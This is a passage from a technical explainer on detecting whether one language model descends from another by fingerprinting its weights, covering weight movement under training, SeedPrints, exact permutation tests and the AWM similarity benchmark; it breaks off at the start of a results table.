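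Much longer training can break the straight low-loss path between a model and its descendants. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* reports that loss rises by 6.7 to 7.8 nats (units based on natural logarithms) between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its programming and mathematics descendants. With a rise of that size, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability 800 to 2,400 times lower. The path can therefore disappear somewhere between 27 billion tokens of further training and a trillion or more, though these results come from different models and training settings.

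A path test is therefore a poor test of descent. Models with inherited weights can fail it, sometimes even after ordinary fine-tuning. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that small disturbances early in fine-tuning can leave barriers between copies of one language model, and that longer pretraining doesn't always prevent this. Unrelated models can pass a test that allows curved paths, since *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) found curved low-loss paths between independently trained networks. Two models can also keep their units in corresponding positions after their weights have changed too much to mix.

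### How far the weights move

Runwal and colleagues also measured how far each stage moved the weights. They treated the weights as coordinates and divided the length of the change by the length of the original:

relative distance = ‖new weights − old weights‖ ÷ ‖old weights‖

On this measure, the 27 billion tokens of continued pretraining moved Granite 3.3 by 17.5% and Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter model of a different design, by 11.2%. Reinforcement learning then moved each by only 0.03%. More than 90% of the weights changed by over 1% during continued pretraining, compared with about 5% during reinforcement learning. Changing the mix of training text hardly affected how far the weights moved, but it changed the direction. For Granite 3.3, the updates from two different mixes had a cosine similarity of 0.52, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

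In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after training and counted the weights that stayed the same. Reinforcement learning and related preference training left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by running more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning directly on a pretrained model, 86% of the weights were unchanged. The changed weights were spread through nearly every matrix in the network. When the researchers repeated two training runs but allowed only those weights to change, they got almost the same models.

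The exact shares depend on how the weights are stored. The commonly used 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant digits, so rounding hides any change smaller than a few tenths of a percent. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a measure that allows for this rounding and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, the share of weights that appeared unchanged fell sharply. Reinforcement learning therefore computes changes to many more weights than the count suggests, but most of those changes are too small to appear in the released file.

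Further training changes the weights only slightly. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning moved the main matrices of a 14-billion-parameter model by about 0.1%. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a low-rank adapter, the figure was 0.015%. No individual weight in either model moved by more than 1% of the typical spread of the weights in its matrix.

*On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation on Qwen3-8B. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own answers and a teacher model grades each token. Supervised fine-tuning left 8.1% of the weights unchanged, on-policy distillation 51.6% and reinforcement learning 77.2%. Supervised fine-tuning changed the weight matrices' singular values (how strongly they stretch their inputs) by roughly one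 part in 1,000, on-policy distillation by one in 10,000 and reinforcement learning by one in 100,000. The comparison is somewhat uneven because distillation and reinforcement learning started from the supervised model. *ISO* (2026) found the same large gap between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in two models made from Qwen2.5-14B. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore change nine weights in ten while barely affecting the larger structure of the matrices.

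Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning changes the weights so little because the model trains on text close to what it would already write. Raising the probability of one of its own answers takes a smaller adjustment than learning to imitate answers from another source.

### What weight decay should erase

Small movements explain why a base model remains recognisable after reinforcement learning or a short fine-tune. They can't explain a match after trillions of tokens, because developers usually train with weight decay, which shrinks each weight slightly at every step to stop the weights from growing too large. In the common version, each step changes a weight w as follows:

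new w = (1 − ηλ) × w − η × u

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the decay and u is the correction calculated from the batch. With a constant learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, each step removes one part in 100,000 of the existing weight. After T steps, the share that comes directly from the starting weight is

(1 − 0.00001)^T ≈ e^(−T/100,000).

This share falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 100,000 steps, or every 400 billion tokens if each step uses 4 million. At that rate, a run of 5.5 trillion tokens has 1.375 million steps and leaves e^(−13.75), or about one millionth, of the starting weights, with accumulated corrections making up the rest.

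The result depends heavily on these settings, which are illustrative and not Alibaba's. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run and often exempt some weights from decay. If the average learning rate were half as high, about 0.1% of the starting weights would remain. If it were a tenth as high, a quarter would remain. Larger batches would also preserve more, because training on the same text would take fewer steps.

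Models still match after this much training. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran several tests on 58 public models, including a version of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. Two tests that compare weights ranked all the derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B above every unrelated model.

If decay did remove nearly all of the direct share, the match must come from the corrections. Most likely, training keeps rebuilding the arrangement it started with. As decay weakens a unit, the predictions that rely on it get worse, and the next corrections strengthen it again in the same place, because later layers still take its output from that position. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not an experimental result, and it assumes that the actual settings were close enough to the illustrative ones for decay to matter.

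Some evidence from reinforcement learning supports the idea that the arrangement of a model's existing weights steers later updates. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared five models trained from the same base on different data and with different algorithms. In one middle layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55% to 60%, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The extra overlap disappeared when the researchers rotated the base model's internal coordinates without changing its outputs. So where updates landed depended on how the base model arranged its computation, not only on what it computed.

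### SeedPrints: a preference that exists before training

Random starting weights also bias a model's predictions in measurable ways. A program generates these weights from a number called a seed, and a different seed gives different weights. Tong and colleagues fed 10,000 sequences of random tokens to a small untrained model with the same design as Llama 2. In 80% of cases, the predicted next token came from about 20% of the vocabulary. With another seed, the model predicted other tokens most often.

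*Transformers Are Born Biased*, a follow-up by Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), measured how strong the preference can be. One untrained 1.2-billion-parameter model with a GPT-2 design predicted the same token for 6.35% of long random inputs. With a different seed, it predicted another token for 10.2% of them. An even spread over the vocabulary would give each token about 0.002%. The effect was much weaker in small models with a Llama 2 design, which predicted their most frequent token less than 0.1% of the time.

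The preference arises in two steps. First, the hidden units treat positive and negative inputs differently, which pushes the internal vectors for unrelated inputs towards a common direction. After one simplified layer, the average cosine similarity between these vectors is about 1/π, or 0.32. Attention then averages over the tokens in a sequence. Averaging T tokens keeps the common part of the vectors but shrinks the individual parts, so the similarity becomes

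T ÷ (T + π − 1),

which is 0.98 for 128 tokens. The random weights determine the common direction, and the tokens whose output weights happen to point the same way get high scores on almost any input.

Training changes these preferences drastically but doesn't remove them entirely. For each favoured token, Tong and colleagues ranked random inputs by how likely they made the model to choose it, then compared the rankings before and after training. The correlation was only about 0.006, but it stayed above the correlation for unrelated models and levelled off instead of falling to zero. This trace differs from the memory of training order that some tests look for in a model's outputs.

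Their test for whether a suspect model descends from a base model has four steps:

1. Feed both models the same random inputs. These are random vectors, not real tokens, so neither model can have memorised them.
2. Find the output dimensions with the lowest average score in each model, and keep those that appear on both lists.
3. For each of these dimensions, rank the inputs by their scores in each model and calculate how well the two rankings agree. The measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs of inputs that both models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.
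4. Compare these correlations with the correlations between two sets of pure random numbers. If the models' correlations are significantly higher, with a p-value below 0.01, report a shared lineage.

The outputs can be either the token scores or the last internal vector before them. The internal vector gave clearer results in most experiments. In the follow-up, Li and colleagues switched from the lowest-scoring to the highest-scoring dimensions and applied the same selection to the random numbers. The table shows results from the original version, using internal vectors.

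| Comparison | Further training | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Four small models with their own random starting weights | 10 billion tokens | 3 × 10⁻³ to 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| The same four with another seed's starting weights | 10 billion tokens, same text and order | 0.10 to 0.49 |
| Small trained model with its descendants | Children's stories or program code | Below 10⁻⁶⁸ |
| The same base with models from another seed | Children's stories or program code | 0.83 to 0.90 |
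| Llama 2 7B with Llama-2-finance | 5 million tokens | 1 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| Llama 2 7B with Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million tokens | 1 × 10⁻⁹⁶ |
| Llama 2 7B with WizardMath | 1.8 billion tokens | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Llama 2 7B with Meditron, a medical model | 48 billion tokens | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Llama 2 7B with Code Llama | 500 billion tokens | 2 × 10⁻³ |

The second row is the best evidence that the test detects the random start and not the training data, because the test distinguished models trained on the same text in the same order. On the full set of 58 public models, the test had an AUC of 0.992, about the same as the two tests that compare weights (0.995 and 0.994). The 2026 conference version of *SeedPrints* adds experiments on large-scale pretraining and reports that the signal remains detectable throughout.

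Tong and colleagues also report that four rival methods missed the small Llama-style model's descendant after it trained on program code. This was partly because the researchers applied a cut-off of 0.8 to all four. A plain cosine similarity of all the weights gave 0.59 for the true descendant and 0.30 for the unrelated model, so a cut-off between those values would have distinguished them.

SeedPrints requires access to the weights, because the investigator has to feed in vectors and read internal values. The internal-vector version compares dimensions by position, so it works only if both models keep them in the same order. The controls with matched training data used a handful of small models, too few to confirm a false-positive rate of 1%. The test also treats the correlations for different dimensions as independent, although they all come from the same inputs and the same two networks.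 This could make the p-values too small.

The signal also weakens as training gets longer. Code Llama's p-value of 0.002 is enough to check a single suspected base model, but in a search through 1.5 million unrelated models, about 3,000 would score that well by chance. The weight test mentioned earlier gives a far smaller p-value.

### Compute spent is not distance moved

The 6ND formula doesn't include the learning rate, which largely determines how far each training step moves the weights. A developer who divides the learning rate by 100 pays the same for GPUs but moves the weights much less. Doubling the tokens per step doubles the compute for that step without making the update any bigger.

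With Adam, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, η, or less. Over T steps, the total movement is about η × T if every step pushes in the same direction, and about η × √T if the directions are random. A reinforcement learning run with 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001 would therefore move a typical weight by between 0.00003 and 0.001, even though it could use a great deal of GPU time to generate its answers. Continued pretraining for 100,000 steps at 0.0001 would move it by at least 0.03, ignoring decay, which is more than the spread of about 0.02 that developers often give the starting weights.

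The next table compares compute with distance for some of the models above. The two distances for 27 billion tokens come from Runwal and colleagues. The others are converted from the cosine similarities in Tong and colleagues' comparison with Llama 2, assuming that training did not change the overall size of the weights.

| Derived model | Further training | Compute by 6ND (FLOP) | Relative distance |
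|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance 7B | 5 million tokens | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 6.5% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 370 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 5.5% |
| WizardMath 7B | 1.8 billion | 7 × 10¹⁹ | Under 1% |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 27 billion | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 11% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 27 billion | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 17.5% |
| Meditron 7B | 48 billion | 2 × 10²¹ | Under 1% |
| Code Llama 7B | 500 billion | 2 × 10²² | 79% |

WizardMath had 360 times as much further training as Llama-2-finance but ended up closer to Llama 2, probably because their training settings differed. Meditron's figure is less certain, because a second measure in the same comparison places it farther from Llama 2 than any other derivative except Code Llama.

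How far the weights move doesn't determine how much a model's behaviour changes, either. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that large models keep the same benchmark scores when random noise moves their weights by a moderate amount. Yet ten steps of training on harmful examples broke Qwen2.5-7B's safety behaviour but left its other abilities intact. A model can therefore seem very different from its base when its weights have barely changed.

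Nor does a large distance amount to erasure, since Code Llama's origin is still detectable after a move of 79%.

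## Can an exact statistical test on weights detect a shared origin?

An exact test can detect a shared origin if the investigator has both models' weights, the models have the same architecture, and nobody has rearranged the weights since training. Zhu and colleagues built such a test, which relies on fine-tuning leaving a model's units in the same order. For unrelated models, it gives a p-value of 0.01 or less only one time in a hundred, whatever text the developers trained them on. Their second test also works on rearranged weights and on models of different sizes, but nobody has proved that its p-values are correct.

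### Shuffled copies of a model

The null hypothesis is that the two models had independent random initialisations. The test treats everything else about training as fixed, including the text, the order of the batches and the learning rate. Two models trained on identical text from independent initialisations therefore count as unrelated.

To calculate a p-value, the investigator needs to know how similar two unrelated models would look. Training hundreds of models to find out would be far too expensive. Shuffling the hidden units of one existing model costs very little, and each shuffled copy is a model that the original training run was equally likely to produce, under two conditions:

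1. The developer drew the starting weights of all the units in a layer from the same distribution, so no order was more likely than another.
2. The training algorithm treats all units alike, so shuffling them before training has the same effect as shuffling them afterwards.

Standard practice meets both conditions. An algorithm that set each unit's learning rate by its position would violate the second, but developers have no obvious reason to use one. Language model developers now rarely use dropout, which switches off random units during training. Dropout requires a more general proof, which Zhu and colleagues provide.

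The simplest version of the test has three steps:

1. Measure the distance between the two models' weights.
2. Shuffle the first model's units at random and measure the distance again. Repeat this until there are 99 shuffled copies.
3. Rank the original distance among all 100.

If the models are unrelated, the second model's weights contain no information about the order of the first model's units. The original distance is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a one in a hundred chance of being the smallest, which would give a p-value of 0.01. This p-value is exact because it comes from counting equally likely cases and doesn't depend on any assumption about what trained weights look like. The training text can't affect it, because the two conditions hold for any text.

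Only the first model has to meet the conditions, so a developer who uses their own model as the first can rely on a low p-value without trusting the suspect model's maker. Zhu and colleagues point out that the developer also sets the false-positive rate directly by choosing the p-value cut-off.

Shuffling also makes the raw distance between weights a usable measure. Earlier researchers had rejected it because some derived models are farther from their base than unrelated models are. By ranking the distance against those for shuffled copies, Zhu and colleagues correctly classified every pair they reported, perhaps because the copies provide an expected distance for each pair.

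### A faster version

With 99 copies, the p-value can't go below 0.01, and reaching one in 100 million would take about 100 million copies. The faster version needs no copies. It relies on the fact that, for unrelated models, the best way to pair up their units is equally likely to be any of the possible orders. For each layer, the investigator does the following:

1. Compare each hidden unit in one model with each hidden unit in the other, using the cosine similarity of their input weights.
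2. Find the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.
3. Calculate how closely the matching follows the identity order, in which unit 1 matches unit 1, unit 2 matches unit 2, and so on. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, r = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of units and d is the difference between the two positions in each matched pair.
4. Convert the correlation to a p-value.

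Fisher's method then combines the layers' p-values by adding their logarithms and calculating how often unrelated models would have a total at least as low. This is valid because the units in one layer can be in any order regardless of the order in the others, so the layers provide independent evidence.

For example, a layer might have four units, each with two input weights. In the base model the weights are (2, 0), (0, 3), (−1, −1) and (1, −2). After further training they are (3, 1), (−1, 2), (−2, −1) and (2, −2). The table shows the cosine similarities.

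| | Derived unit 1 | Derived unit 2 | Derived unit 3 | Derived unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base unit 1 | **0.95** | −0.45 | −0.89 | 0.71 |
| Base unit 2 | 0.32 | **0.89** | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Base unit 3 | −0.89 | −0.32 | **0.95** | 0.00 |
| Base unit 4 | 0.14 | −1.00 | 0.00 | **0.95** |

Every weight has changed, but the best matching still pairs each unit with the unit of the same number, so the correlation is 1. Only one of the 24 possible orders of four units gives a correlation of 1, so the p-value is 1/24, or 0.042. If the best matching had swapped units 3 and 4, the correlation would be 0.8. Four of the 24 orders give a correlation of at least 0.8, so the p-value would be 4/24, or 0.17.

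Suppose a second layer also matches perfectly. The product of the two p-values is 1/576, or 0.0017, and the chance that two random p-values have a product that small is

0.0017 × (1 − ln 0.0017) ≈ 0.013.

With 32 such layers, the combined p-value would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, even though each layer has only four units.

A 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers with 11,008 hidden units each. That is too many units to count every possible order, so the test uses a standard approximation to the distribution of Spearman's correlation. This faster version is therefore only very nearly exact. The approximation is poor for a handful of units, but with thousands the error is too small to matter at any cut-off an investigator would use.

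With so many units, even a weak correlation is strong evidence of a shared origin. If one unit in ten still matches its original and the rest match at random, the correlation should be roughly 0.1, which gives a p-value below 10⁻²⁵ from a single layer. Further training would have to disrupt nearly all the units in nearly every layer to hide the relation.

A variant of the test compares the units' activations (the values they produce when the model runs) instead of their weights. The investigator feeds both models the same sequences of random tokens and matches the units whose activations are most alike.

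### Results on 21 public models

Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture. The models belong to six families, each descended from a different model trained from scratch. Of the 210 pairs, 69 are related. The faster test detected all 69, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ whether it compared weights or activations. For the 141 unrelated pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

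The table shows eight comparisons with Llama 2 7B.

| Model | Derived from Llama 2? | Distance, with 99 shuffled copies | Matching by weights | Matching by activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B (the first version) | No | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 1.1 | No | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
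| Orca 2 | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | Yes | 0.01 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Next-token probabilities are misleading for all four derived models, including Code Llama, because their predictions differ more from Llama 2's than the first LLaMA's do. The weight test also works on larger models. Among those with 70 billion parameters, it linked Miqu, a leaked Mistral model, to Llama 2.

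Llemma, which was built on Code Llama, had the most further training of the four. Zhu and colleagues put the total at 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of Llama 2's own pretraining. *Llemma* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) gives 200 billion tokens on top of Code Llama's 500 billion, but the run stopped early, after 42,000 steps of about 4 million tokens each, or about 170 billion tokens. The total was therefore probably closer to 670 billion, about a third of Llama 2's pretraining. This further training had no measurable effect on the exact test's ability to detect Llemma's origin.

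### Detecting rewritten weights

Rewriting a model's weights without changing its outputs takes almost no compute. Zhu and colleagues rewrote Llama 2 and two of its fine-tuned versions this way. The faster test then gave p-values between 0.24 and 0.86, like those for unrelated models. HuRef, an earlier similarity score, also failed.

Their second test still detected all three. It depends on a feature of the Llama architecture that many other language models share. Each hidden unit has two sets of input weights, called gate and up. The unit calculates one number from each set, applies a simple function to the gate number, and multiplies the result by the up number. Moving a unit's gate weights to another position without its up weights would multiply the wrong numbers together and change the output.

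The investigator runs the same ordinary text through both models and matches their units twice, once by their gate numbers and once by their up numbers. The test then correlates the two matchings with each other instead of with the identity order. Suppose the four base units in the earlier example corresponded to units 3, 1, 4 and 2 of the suspect. The first test would compare 3, 1, 4, 2 with 1, 2, 3, 4 and get a correlation of 0. In the second test, both matchings would be 3, 1, 4, 2, so the correlation would be 1. Unrelated models have no true correspondence between units, so their two matchings should agree only by chance.

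Zhu and colleagues suspect that nobody can reorder the gate weights separately and keep the outputs the same, but they haven't proved it, and they can't list every possible way to rewrite a network. As a tougher check, they took each of the 32 layers of Vicuna 1.5 separately and replaced its hidden units with twice as many new ones, which started from random weights and learned to reproduce the old layer's outputs. They then compared each new layer with the same layer in Llama 2. For 30 of the 32 layers, the second test gave a value below 10⁻³²². The weakest result, 10⁻²⁶, came from a replacement that copied its layer poorly.

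These new units inherited no weights, yet the test still linked them to the old ones, so it must respond to what the units compute as well as to inherited weights. Zhu and colleagues use this to test models that have no gate weights, such as GPT-2. They train a gated layer to imitate the first layer of each model, then compare the two imitations. A medical fine-tune of GPT-2 scored 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ against its base, while the original GPT and GPT-2, which OpenAI trained separately, scored 0.36.

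### Could unrelated models fail the second test?

If the second test responds to what units compute, it might wrongly identify two unrelated models as related because they learned similar units from similar text. To check, Zhu and colleagues trained OLMo, an open 7-billion-parameter model, twice on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the text. They ran the tests after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens, and no p-value was low enough to suggest a relation.

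The second test's values did fall each time, from 0.81 to 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. Four random numbers come out in descending order one time in 24, so this is only weak evidence of a trend. But 18 billion tokens is under 1% of what Llama 2 trained on, so the experiment can't show what would have happened with more training.

The results on public models are more reassuring because those models had far more training. On the 141 unrelated pairs, the second test's values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. However, these pairs come from only six families, which can be combined in 15 ways. That is enough to check that unrelated models score 0.05 or lower roughly 5% of the time, but not to measure how often they would score as low as 10⁻²⁰. A result of 10⁻³⁰⁰ from the second test is far lower than any seen for unrelated models, but it isn't the literal probability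 that they would score that low.

### Tracing individual layers

The second test can compare any layer of one model with any layer of another, even if the layers have different numbers of units. Zhu and colleagues used it to trace the pruned Llama 3.2 models to Llama 3.1 8B. Meta's announcement of these models, *Llama 3.2* (2024), doesn't list the layers the company kept.

For the 3-billion-parameter model, the test compared all 896 pairs of layers and counted any value below 0.0001 as a match. If the values behave like p-values, chance would produce about 0.09 matches on average. All 28 layers of the small model matched layers of the original, in the same order. The original's four unmatched layers were numbers 11, 17, 23 and 29. Their even spacing suggests that Meta removed every sixth layer from that part of the network, and chance matches are unlikely to produce that pattern. Within the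 first layer, the 8,192 units that Meta kept were spread across the original's 14,336.

Zhu and colleagues say they identified the source of every layer in the 1-billion-parameter model, but their table lists matches for only 13 of the 16. Layers 7 to 11 match every third layer of the original, from 9 to 21. If that pattern continued, the three unmatched layers came from the original's layers 24, 27 and 30.

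These models had up to 9 trillion tokens of further training, according to Meta's model card, *LLaMA 3.2 1B*. That is 12 times the 750 billion that Zhu and colleagues count for Llemma. Training the larger of Meta's two models took 460,000 H100-hours, which would cost about $1.3 million at $2.74 an hour. During this training, Meta had the small models imitate the token probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. That might have helped preserve the match, so the result doesn't show whether the match would survive 9 trillion tokens of unrelated training.

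Models can also share only some of their parts. StripedHyena-Nous-7B combines components from Mistral 7B with a different design. In its first layer, the attention query weights matched Mistral's with a p-value of 10⁻¹⁸⁹, but the gate and up weights showed no significant match (p = 0.52 and 0.72). A single result for the whole model would not have shown this difference.

### P-values that rest on an assumption

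Very small p-values don't always come from an exact test. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare two models' embeddings, the tables that store a list of numbers for each token. They find the rotation that best aligns one table with the other. For a derived model, this should be close to no rotation at all, or to a simple reordering of the columns. For unrelated models, they assume that every rotation is equally likely, which gives

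p ≈ n! × e^(−c²/2),

where n is the number of columns and c measures how close the rotation is to a reordering. The factor n! allows for the number of orders searched.

This assumption is plausible but less certain to hold than the symmetry behind the exact test, because unrelated models learn from many of the same words in similar contexts and their embeddings may share some structure. As a check, Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models from two random seeds on two datasets. Models with the same seed matched, but those with different seeds didn't, even when trained on the same text.

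The method also links both small Llama 3.2 models to Llama 3.1 8B. It detects the origin of the upcycled Qwen2-57B-A14B despite an extra-training ratio of about 1.2.

Another of their experiments supports the idea that training rebuilds a model's original arrangement. They deleted all the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced them with a table of zeros for a different vocabulary, and trained the whole model on 12 billion tokens. After 1.6 billion tokens, the new embeddings did not significantly match the originals. After 3.3 billion, 828 of the 896 columns had returned to their old positions, and after 4.8 billion all of them had. The new table started with nothing from the old one, but the rest of the network still read each kind of information from the same position as before.

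### What kind of relation?

A low p-value is evidence against independent starting weights, which isn't quite the same as evidence of copying. If two teams happened to use the same architecture, initialisation code and seed, their models would start with identical weights, and the test could correctly reject independence even though neither team copied the other's trained model. An investigator should rule this out before making an accusation, especially for small models built with standard software.

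A high p-value does not rule out distillation, because a student model trained from its own random initialization counts as independent of its teacher.

Both tests require the weights of both models, so an outsider can't use them on a model that a company offers only through a website. The output tests from Kuditipudi and colleagues instead require the order of the base model's training text. The researchers suggest that a developer unwilling to disclose the full order could disclose part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

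Even with both sets of weights, the tests can't show which model came first. Vicuna 1.5 and Code Llama test as related because both descend from Llama 2, though neither descends from the other. Zhu and colleagues leave reconstructing family trees to future work, and Zhang and Goldstein's method has the same limitation. Chen and colleagues go somewhat further by comparing the directions in which weight matrices act most strongly, which lets them distinguish between models from one base that had different amounts of fine-tuning data or different kinds of training. But their main similarity score is a correlation, which has the same value in either order, so an investigator still needs release dates or training records to establish which model was built on the other.

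## Which weight fingerprints survive trillions of tokens of further training?

AWM, a method from 2025, still linked Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to its base model after 5.5 trillion tokens of further training. The pair's score was about 25 times higher than that of any unrelated pair in the same benchmark. Two earlier methods, HuRef and REEF, could not distinguish the pair from unrelated models.

Unlike the exact test, these methods give a similarity score with no p-value, so a score means little until the investigator knows how unrelated models score. Scores based on the details of the weights tend to fade as training continues. Those based on broad statistics last longer, but unrelated models often score high on them too.

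### Four similarity scores

Most of these methods use the attention matrices. In each layer, the network multiplies every token's internal vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much information passes between them, and the value carries that information. A fourth matrix, the output matrix, feeds the result back into the rest of the network.

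According to *modelDNA* (2026), **HuRef** (2024) builds on the finding that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning barely change the direction of a model's weights, treated as one long list of numbers. Comparing the weights directly would reveal this unless someone had rewritten them without changing the model's outputs. HuRef therefore compares products of matrices that the network uses together, such as query and key, because such rewriting cancels out in the product. If a query weight of 2 becomes 20 and the matching key weight of 3 becomes 0.3, their product is still 6.

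**REEF** (2024) compares what happens inside the models when they run, using fingerprints it calls "representation encodings". The investigator gives both models the same prompts and records an internal vector from each model for each prompt. The score is high if prompts with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other.

**The standard-deviation method** reduces each attention matrix to a single number. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, calculate the standard deviation σ of all the weights in a matrix, which measures how widely they spread around their average. For a model with L layers, the query matrices give the sequence

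S = (σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_L).

The key, value and output matrices give three more sequences. The method rescales each sequence to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculates the correlation between the two models' sequences:

ρ = corr(S_A, S_B).

A high correlation means the spread of the weights rises and falls at the same layers in both models. If one model has fewer layers, the method stretches its sequence by interpolation. The method reduces a 28-layer model to 112 numbers, which don't change if someone reorders the model's units.

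**AWM**, short for "accurate weight-matrix fingerprint", keeps much more detail. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, compare two models in four steps:

1. Take the tokens that both vocabularies contain and compare the columns of the two embedding tables. Find the one-to-one matching of columns with the highest total cosine similarity, ignoring signs, and note which matched columns have opposite signs.
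2. Put the first model's query and key matrices in the matching order, and flip signs where needed.
3. In each layer, compare the two query matrices with each other and the two key matrices with each other, using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA).
4. Average the absolute values of the results over all layers.

If the models have different numbers of layers, AWM first finds the best way to pair them up.

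CKA compares the relations between a matrix's rows instead of the rows themselves. It calculates the dot product of every pair of rows, then checks how well the resulting table agrees with the other matrix's table:

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(XXᵀ, YYᵀ) ÷ √(HSIC(XXᵀ, XXᵀ) × HSIC(YYᵀ, YYᵀ)).

XXᵀ is the table of dot products between the rows of X, and HSIC is a type of covariance between two such tables. Rotating all the rows together changes the weights but not the dot products. For example, the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have pairwise dot products of 0, 1 and 1. A quarter turn changes the rows to (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1) but leaves their dot products the same. This matters because some rotations of the query and key matrices leave a model's attention unchanged.

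Ordinary CKA tends to give unrelated matrices a score above zero. AWM uses an unbiased version, which leaves out each row's product with itself and corrects for the number of rows. The unbiased version accounts for most of AWM's advantage. On models with continued pretraining, it raised the average gap between related and unrelated pairs from 11 standard deviations to 218.

AWM takes under 30 seconds on an Nvidia 3090, a consumer graphics card, and works even if the two models' vocabularies share only about 100 tokens. Zeng and colleagues also rewrote five models without changing their outputs, and AWM scored each as 100% similar to its original.

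### The AWM benchmark

Zeng and colleagues tested the methods on 60 pairs of a base model and a model derived from it, ten for each of six kinds of modification: supervised fine-tuning, continued pretraining, reinforcement learning, upcycling, pruning, and extension to images, audio or video. For comparison, they took ten unrelated models with about 7 billion parameters and ten with about 13 billion, and paired each model with every other in its size group, which gave 90 unrelated pairs.

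Each result is a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between a pair's similarity and the average for the unrelated pairs. The table shows the ten pairs with continued pretraining. The AWM similarities in the last column are converted from the Z-scores using the published average for unrelated pairs.

| Base model | Derived model | Further tokens | HuRef Z | REEF Z | AWM Z | AWM similarity |
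|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Code Llama | 520 billion | 9.4 | 1.3 | 251 | 71% |
| Llama 2 7B | Code Llama Python | 620 billion | 9.2 | 1.8 | 253 | 71% |
| Llama 2 7B | Llemma | 700 billion | 8.2 | 1.7 | 250 | 71% |
| Llama 2 70B | Code Llama | 520 billion | 3.4 | 1.9 | 241 | 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | Code Llama Python | 620 billion | 2.8 | 1.9 | 233 | 66% |
| Gemma 2B | CodeGemma | 500 billion | 29.0 | 0.3 | 198 | 56% |
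| Gemma 7B | CodeGemma | 500 billion | 39.5 | 1.5 | 269 | 76% |
| Qwen2 7B | Qwen2-Math | 700 billion | 1.0 | 1.1 | 183 | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5-Math | 1 trillion | 0.3 | 1.0 | 178 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.5 trillion | 0.6 | 1.3 | 135 | 38% |

HuRef's Z-score of 0.57 for Qwen2.5-Coder is typical of an unrelated pair. AWM's Z-score of 135 is far outside the range for unrelated models, none of which had a similarity above 1.5%.

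The number of further training tokens alone doesn't predict how much similarity remains. HuRef did slightly worse on Qwen2.5-Math than on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had more than five times as much further training. The ratio of further training tokens to original training tokens doesn't predict it either. Qwen2.5-Math has a ratio of only 0.06 and kept 50% of its similarity by AWM's measure, while Code Llama 7B has a ratio of about 0.25 and kept 71%. Different learning rates may explain this.

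The two models derived from Qwen2.5 7B also suggest that similarity doesn't fall at a steady rate. One trillion tokens of further training halved AWM's score, but 5.5 trillion in a separate run reduced it only to 38%. Two runs on different data are too few to establish a curve, but they don't suggest that a few trillion more tokens would lower the score to that of unrelated models.

The next table shows how many of the derived models each method detected when its cut-off allowed a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

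| Modification | HuRef | REEF | Standard deviations | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
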